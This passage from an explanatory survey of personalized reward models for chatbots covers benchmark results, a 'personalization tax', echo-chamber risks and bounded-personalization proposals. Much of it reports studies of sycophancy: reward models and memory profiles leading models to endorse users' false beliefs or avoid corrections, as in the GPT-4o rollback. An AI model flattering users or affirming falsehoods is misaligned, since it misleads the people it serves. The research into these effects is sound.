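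Unlike these two methods, GPO doesn't have to be trained on data from the user it serves, and it worked best for new users on Personal-LLM. With 30 comparisons from a new user it reached 83%, and with 100 it reached 85%, the same as a separate model trained on that user's full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, about the same as one reward model for everyone. On the Personalized Soups data, however, GPO did no better than guessing, and more training data didn't help. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the users disagree.

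A method can have the highest average accuracy and still serve unusual users poorly. In Personal-LLM, the majority vote matches the minority user's choices only a third of the time. The single reward model predicted 35% of those choices correctly, which is worse than chance. Learned embeddings reached 57% for this user and 83% to 95% for each of the other seven. A separate model reached 71% for the minority user. GPO did best, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two other users.

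VPL's accuracy was identical to the single reward model's for all eight users, including 35% for the minority user. Posterior collapse would produce this pattern, but Dong and colleagues didn't test for it.

### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues also asked whether fitting a user's preferences damages a reward model's general judgment. They took a reward model that was good at safety and reasoning, trained it on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They report drops in performance of up to 20%, which they call a personalization tax. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after training on the Personalized Soups data, where the drops were largest.

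| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Separate model per user | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| One model for all users | 70 | 58 | 65 |

The separate models' 20-point loss was on ordinary chat. They also lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. The single model, which isn't personalized, lost more on all three. Training on these data caused the damage, and training on everyone's contradictory choices at once made it worse. The results don't show that personalization itself was a cause. The separate models lost less after training on Personal-LLM (4 points on safety and 1 on reasoning), and nothing on safety or reasoning after training on the Reddit summaries.

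These are also measurements of reward models, and nobody in the study chatted with a policy trained on them. A reward model that misjudges safety would probably make a policy trained on it less safe, but a deployed chatbot has other safeguards, including the penalty for drifting from its starting model and separate safety training. The tax in an actual chatbot could be smaller or larger than 20%.

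### Personalized RewardBench

Accuracy on past choices may also be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is for training. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that tries to separate personal fit from general quality. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with a profile of the user's earlier posts and a rubric listing about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that follows the rubric and another that deliberately avoids it, and the reward model has to prefer the first.

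Human raters scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. On following the rubric, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Scores for general quality were much closer, though not equal. In the society questions, for example, the preferred answers scored 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A reward model can therefore get some pairs right without any information about the user.

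Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions, without the user's profile. Ma and colleagues left profiles out of the main test because general reward models aren't trained to use them, and adding the raw profile made most of these models less accurate. They attribute the good results without profiles to the overlap between what individuals want and what almost everyone wants, such as clear structure and practical advice. Gemini-3-Flash had also written the answers it was judging, which may have raised its accuracy.

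Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99% when it received the true rubric. The gap of more than 20 points is how much accuracy could improve if a model knew what a user wants. It isn't clear how much of what the user wants can be inferred from their earlier posts. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the profile. Giving reward models the predicted rubric often made them more accurate than they were without a profile.

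Versions of VPL and GPO scored between 58% and 68% without profiles, below most of the general reward models. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to replace the user's past choices with written descriptions and train on Chatbot Arena data. It therefore isn't a fair test of what VPL and GPO were designed for.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether scores on the benchmark predict the quality of the answers that a reward model helps produce. They used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 answers from a small policy and to train that policy. Another language model graded the results against each user's rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and final quality was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. For earlier benchmarks based on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the correlation was at most 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that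 their benchmark is a faithful predictor, but correlations of this size among six models could easily be due to chance. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both tests of final quality.

More recent work still relies heavily on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) evaluates its reward models on two versions of UltraFeedback-P and on PersonalLLM. Human ratings have proved harder to predict. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on people's ratings of personalized answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, roughly the same as the stronger language models used as judges. Even trained raters agreed only moderately with each other, and the paper recommends that answers ideally be judged by the users they were written for.

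## Echo chambers, sycophancy and proposed limits

Even a perfect personalized reward model would only predict which answers a user will choose. People sometimes choose answers that flatter them or confirm what they already believe, so a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better answer. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, described this problem before ChatGPT and its main rivals adapted to individual users. They listed likely benefits and harms of personalized chatbots and proposed limits on what users could change. Much of the list is what they call "informed speculation", based on experience with search engines, social media and recommender systems.

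### Benefits and risks in pairs

Kirk and colleagues pair benefits with risks because the two often have the same cause. For example, a chatbot that meets someone's needs better is also easier to become dependent on. The table lists the pairs as revised in 2024.

| Benefit | Paired risk |
|---|---|
| Faster results | Unpaid effort of giving feedback |
| More useful answers | Dependency |
| Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of the user's biases |
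| User control | Profiling |
| Empathy and companionship | Treating the chatbot as a person |
| Inclusion of marginalized groups | Unequal access |
| Representation of diverse views | Polarization |
| Wider participation in shaping AI | Malicious use |
| Higher productivity | Job losses |

Privacy and environmental harm are among the listed risks that have no matching benefit. The privacy risk is hard to avoid because personalization requires data about the user. A system with little data about someone may profile them by filling the gaps with assumptions based on similar people. Even harmless-looking preferences can reveal a user's politics or health, as Gârbacea points out, so a stored user variable may be sensitive too.

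The revised paper, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* after ChatGPT had gained a memory for personal details. It separates respect for values from general usefulness and pairs respect for values with the risk of reinforcing bias. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues also note that the risks depend on how a system learns. Inferring traits from conversation makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely, while learning from explicit ratings does more to reinforce the user's existing preferences. Most personalized reward models learn from explicit choices, so the risk of reinforcing preferences is especially relevant to them.

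### From a mild preference to an echo chamber

The reinforcement comes from a feedback loop. Users can only rate the answers they see, and the system learns from those ratings which answers to show them next.

In a hypothetical example, a user choosing between answers that favor opposing political sides picks their own side 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices scores that side's answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the starting model favors each side equally often, a policy trained with a weak penalty for drifting from it (β = 0.1) will favor the user's side in 98% of its answers. If the developers then ask the user to compare pairs of answers from this policy, only about 3% of the pairs will contain one answer from each side, so the comparisons will rarely show whether the user's views have changed. Choosing pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain,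 as PReF does, would counter this part of the feedback loop.

Kirk and colleagues expect these individual loops to add up to social polarization. People who seldom meet opposing arguments may overestimate how many others agree with them and trust claims from their own side too much. Citizens then share fewer facts to argue from. The evidence Kirk and colleagues cite for these steps comes mostly from social media. Gârbacea suggests that chatbots could have a stronger effect than recommender systems because they also analyze and summarize information for the user.

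A single chatbot for everyone carries the opposite risk. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

### How a reward model learns flattery

Sycophancy can come from the same kind of training data. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, a user picks the one that agrees with them 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then adds ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points to an answer's score. Suppose also that accuracy adds 1 point, which means the user picks the accurate answer 73% of the time when agreement isn't at stake. When the user believes something false, an answer that agrees scores 1.39 and an accurate answer scores 1. A policy that maximizes the score will therefore agree with the false belief every time, even though the user values accuracy.

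A shared reward model can also learn to reward agreement, even without information about who is asking, if most people like agreement and the prompt reveals what the user thinks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this case, defining sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the prompt signals. The paper also considers a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. In its illustration, if 10% of the starting model's answers endorse the false belief, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers returns a sycophantic one 81% of the time.

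Personalization lets the model use opinions that the current prompt doesn't mention but the user's earlier choices may have revealed. It also stops opposite tastes from cancelling out. If half of users pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, the pooled rate is 50% and a shared reward gives agreement no points. Personalized rewards give agreement +1.39 for the first half and −1.39 for the second, so the chatbot becomes more sycophantic with some users and more critical with others.

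### Does training on preferences cause sycophancy?

The 80% in the illustration is much higher than the average in real data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.35 points. The figure was also 59% for Chatbot Arena and was 52% for Community Alignment.

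These averages include many cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. They can also hide people who like flattery much more than others do, for whom a personalized reward would matter most. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models and did not find preference training to be the main cause on any measure. On one measure, sycophancy in OLMo 3 rose by 8.0 points during training on example answers, by 2.2 points during preference training (DPO), and by 11.7 points in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct solutions.

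A reward that favors agreement can teach a model to be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with another language model as the judge, using scoring instructions built around values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One instruction was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they compared a model trained to express the value with one trained to express its opposite. The model trained to express the value agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 cases, by 3 points on average and by 6 points for supportiveness. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and results for 20 random values were mixed. Even so, a user who asks for a "supportive" chatbot could get one that is reluctant to correct them.

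On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

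OpenAI's first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that "a single default can't capture every preference" of 500 million weekly users, which is a reason to personalize. But the incident also shows what can happen when users' approval counts for more in training, and a personalized reward would give that approval more influence.

All of this evidence concerns rewards shared by all users. The earlier experiments with personalized rewards, including those in which Li and colleagues got empty summaries and Dong and colleagues found a personalization tax, don't show whether a policy trained on such a reward agrees with its user's false beliefs more often than one trained on a shared reward.

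### Profiles and memory

Several studies have measured the effect of giving a chatbot information about its user without training it further. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

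| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Estimated change with conversation history | Estimated change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

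The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of their larger effect. Long conversations unrelated to the user also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, so some of the effect of conversation history does not come from personal information.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguished these possibilities more clearly. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, each written for an invented person. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, agreement rose by only 2.4 points. The profile's effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus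 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a model can receive a profile without becoming much more sycophantic.

What a memory system stores also affects sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which users defended a misconception, then asked models a related question that the models had answered correctly without context. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the full conversation, and on 18% to 41% when it had only the notes saved by one of three commercial memory systems. On science and medical questions the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

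The researchers mainly blame the notes, which often record the user's belief but leave out the assistant's correction. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate for the worst system, Mem0, fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right, the notes led models to correct their answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had initially got wrong. The models seem to give the stored belief a lot of weight, whether or not it is true.

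Personalization can also make a chatbot more willing to challenge its user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared answers from nine models with and without an invented user description. In personal advice, another language model judged the personalized answer more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. In debates, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. On factual questions, personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy. A warmer tone doesn't always mean less honest content, although users may not notice the difference.

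These studies varied the information the model had about the user but left the training reward unchanged. A personalized reward could have a stronger effect, because it trains the policy directly to please that user. It could also have a weaker effect if the reward model learned only preferences such as length and tone.

### Do people see a narrower range of views?

Evidence on echo chambers is more limited. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, such as immigration or taxes. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their political views. Adding a student's conversation history made no significant difference on average. But explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when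 it could infer nothing.

This supports one step in Kirk and colleagues' argument, that a chatbot may slant its explanations toward a user's politics if it knows them. Jain and colleagues did not test whether such explanations change anyone's beliefs, or whether the effect grows as the chatbot learns from the user's reactions. They also did not measure polarization, which would require following many people over time.

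### Three tiers of limits

To contain these risks, Kirk and colleagues' 2023 paper proposes dividing control over a chatbot among three ranked parties. No party could override a limit set by a party above it.

- **Law.** The company that supplies the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence, whatever the user wants.
- **Provider.** The model's supplier, or a company that builds a product on it, can add its own restrictions and requirements. It could require the chatbot to give several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal, for example.
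- **User.** Within those limits, users decide what kind of answers they receive.

The 2024 version keeps this hierarchy but presents it as a set of overlapping boundaries. Users can personalize a model in any way that is technically possible, legal and allowed by the provider. One provider might permit far-left or far-right chatbots while another permits only centrist ones. The paper sketches how philosophers might justify the limits but does not choose between these justifications. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, would allow personalization that hurts nobody else. The 2023 version had already acknowledged that it did not settle which restrictions belong in which tier. It also warned that anyone with enough skill and computing power could run an openly available model without the provider's limits.

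This scheme leaves it to the provider to restrict flattery, because telling users what they want to hear is usually legal and users who enjoy it won't forbid it. But providers may profit from the attention that an agreeable chatbot attracts, a danger that Kirk and colleagues themselves raise.

A fixed bonus for accuracy fails for the users who most want flattery. In the flattery illustration, raising the bonus from 1 point to 3 makes the accurate answer win. But for a user who picks the agreeing answer 98% of the time, agreement is worth ln 49 ≈ 3.89 points, so the flattering answer wins despite the larger bonus. A rule that first excludes answers endorsing false claims and then personalizes among the rest avoids this problem, provided the system can tell which claims are false.

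### Bounded personalization and its critics

Gârbacea argues that limits of this kind make personalization defensible, and replies to six objections. Two concern harm: that personalization would destroy the shared standards people need to hold AI companies accountable, and that detailed knowledge of users would make manipulation easier. Gârbacea answers both with "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and difficulty can vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards such as transparency and user control, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea adds that serving everyone the majority's preferences is also a form of manipulation. That is a fair criticism of a single reward, but the two risks aren't equal, because outsiders can inspect one chatbot's slant more easily than millions of private ones.

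The other four objections are practical:

- Current chatbots are good enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried a personalized alternative, and that averages hide the people whom current models serve badly. In the tests on real people's choices, however, results ranged from clear losses to a gain of 8.5 percentage points, so the benefit depends heavily on the method.
- Personalization costs too much and needs too much data. The reply is that small add-ons to a shared model and learning from a few examples keep both manageable.
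- Preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that the others call for better models. The inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest that telling the two apart will be difficult.
- Developers should improve general abilities first. Gârbacea replies that the two goals don't compete, and that an answer pitched at the wrong level fails the user however capable the model is.

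Bounded personalization works best where the boundary is clear. Gârbacea draws it between behavior that mainly affects the user, such as style, tone and emphasis, and behavior that affects others. Political emphasis doesn't fit this division. One answer tailored to a user's politics does little harm to anyone else, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the effect when millions of people receive such answers. A rule requiring accuracy wouldn't prevent this tailoring, because a chatbot in Jain and colleagues' test could describe real policies accurately to every user and still choose the ones that suited each user's politics.

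Gârbacea would therefore also require some diversity of viewpoints, and points out that many people do not want to be in a filter bubble. Chatbots could learn this preference along with users' others. Perhaps they could learn it only by asking, since people may still choose the agreeable answer each time.

Someone would have to decide which topics need diversity, which views count and how much exposure is enough. Suppose 60% of users want chatbots to volunteer opposing views on contested topics and 40% don't. If one rule must apply to everyone, personalization can't satisfy both groups, and the problem of collective choice returns. Gârbacea's own argument against a single reward also applies to shared limits. It starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, and concludes that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values.

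Gârbacea's only answer to who should set the limits is "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", similar to how legal systems make rules for people with different values. This is better than hiding the disagreement in an average, though it doesn't remove it. People can read a published rule, see whom it favors and campaign to change it, which is much harder to do with the weights of a reward model. Limits also require agreement on fewer questions than a single reward does. For example, people don't have to agree on how long a summary should be.
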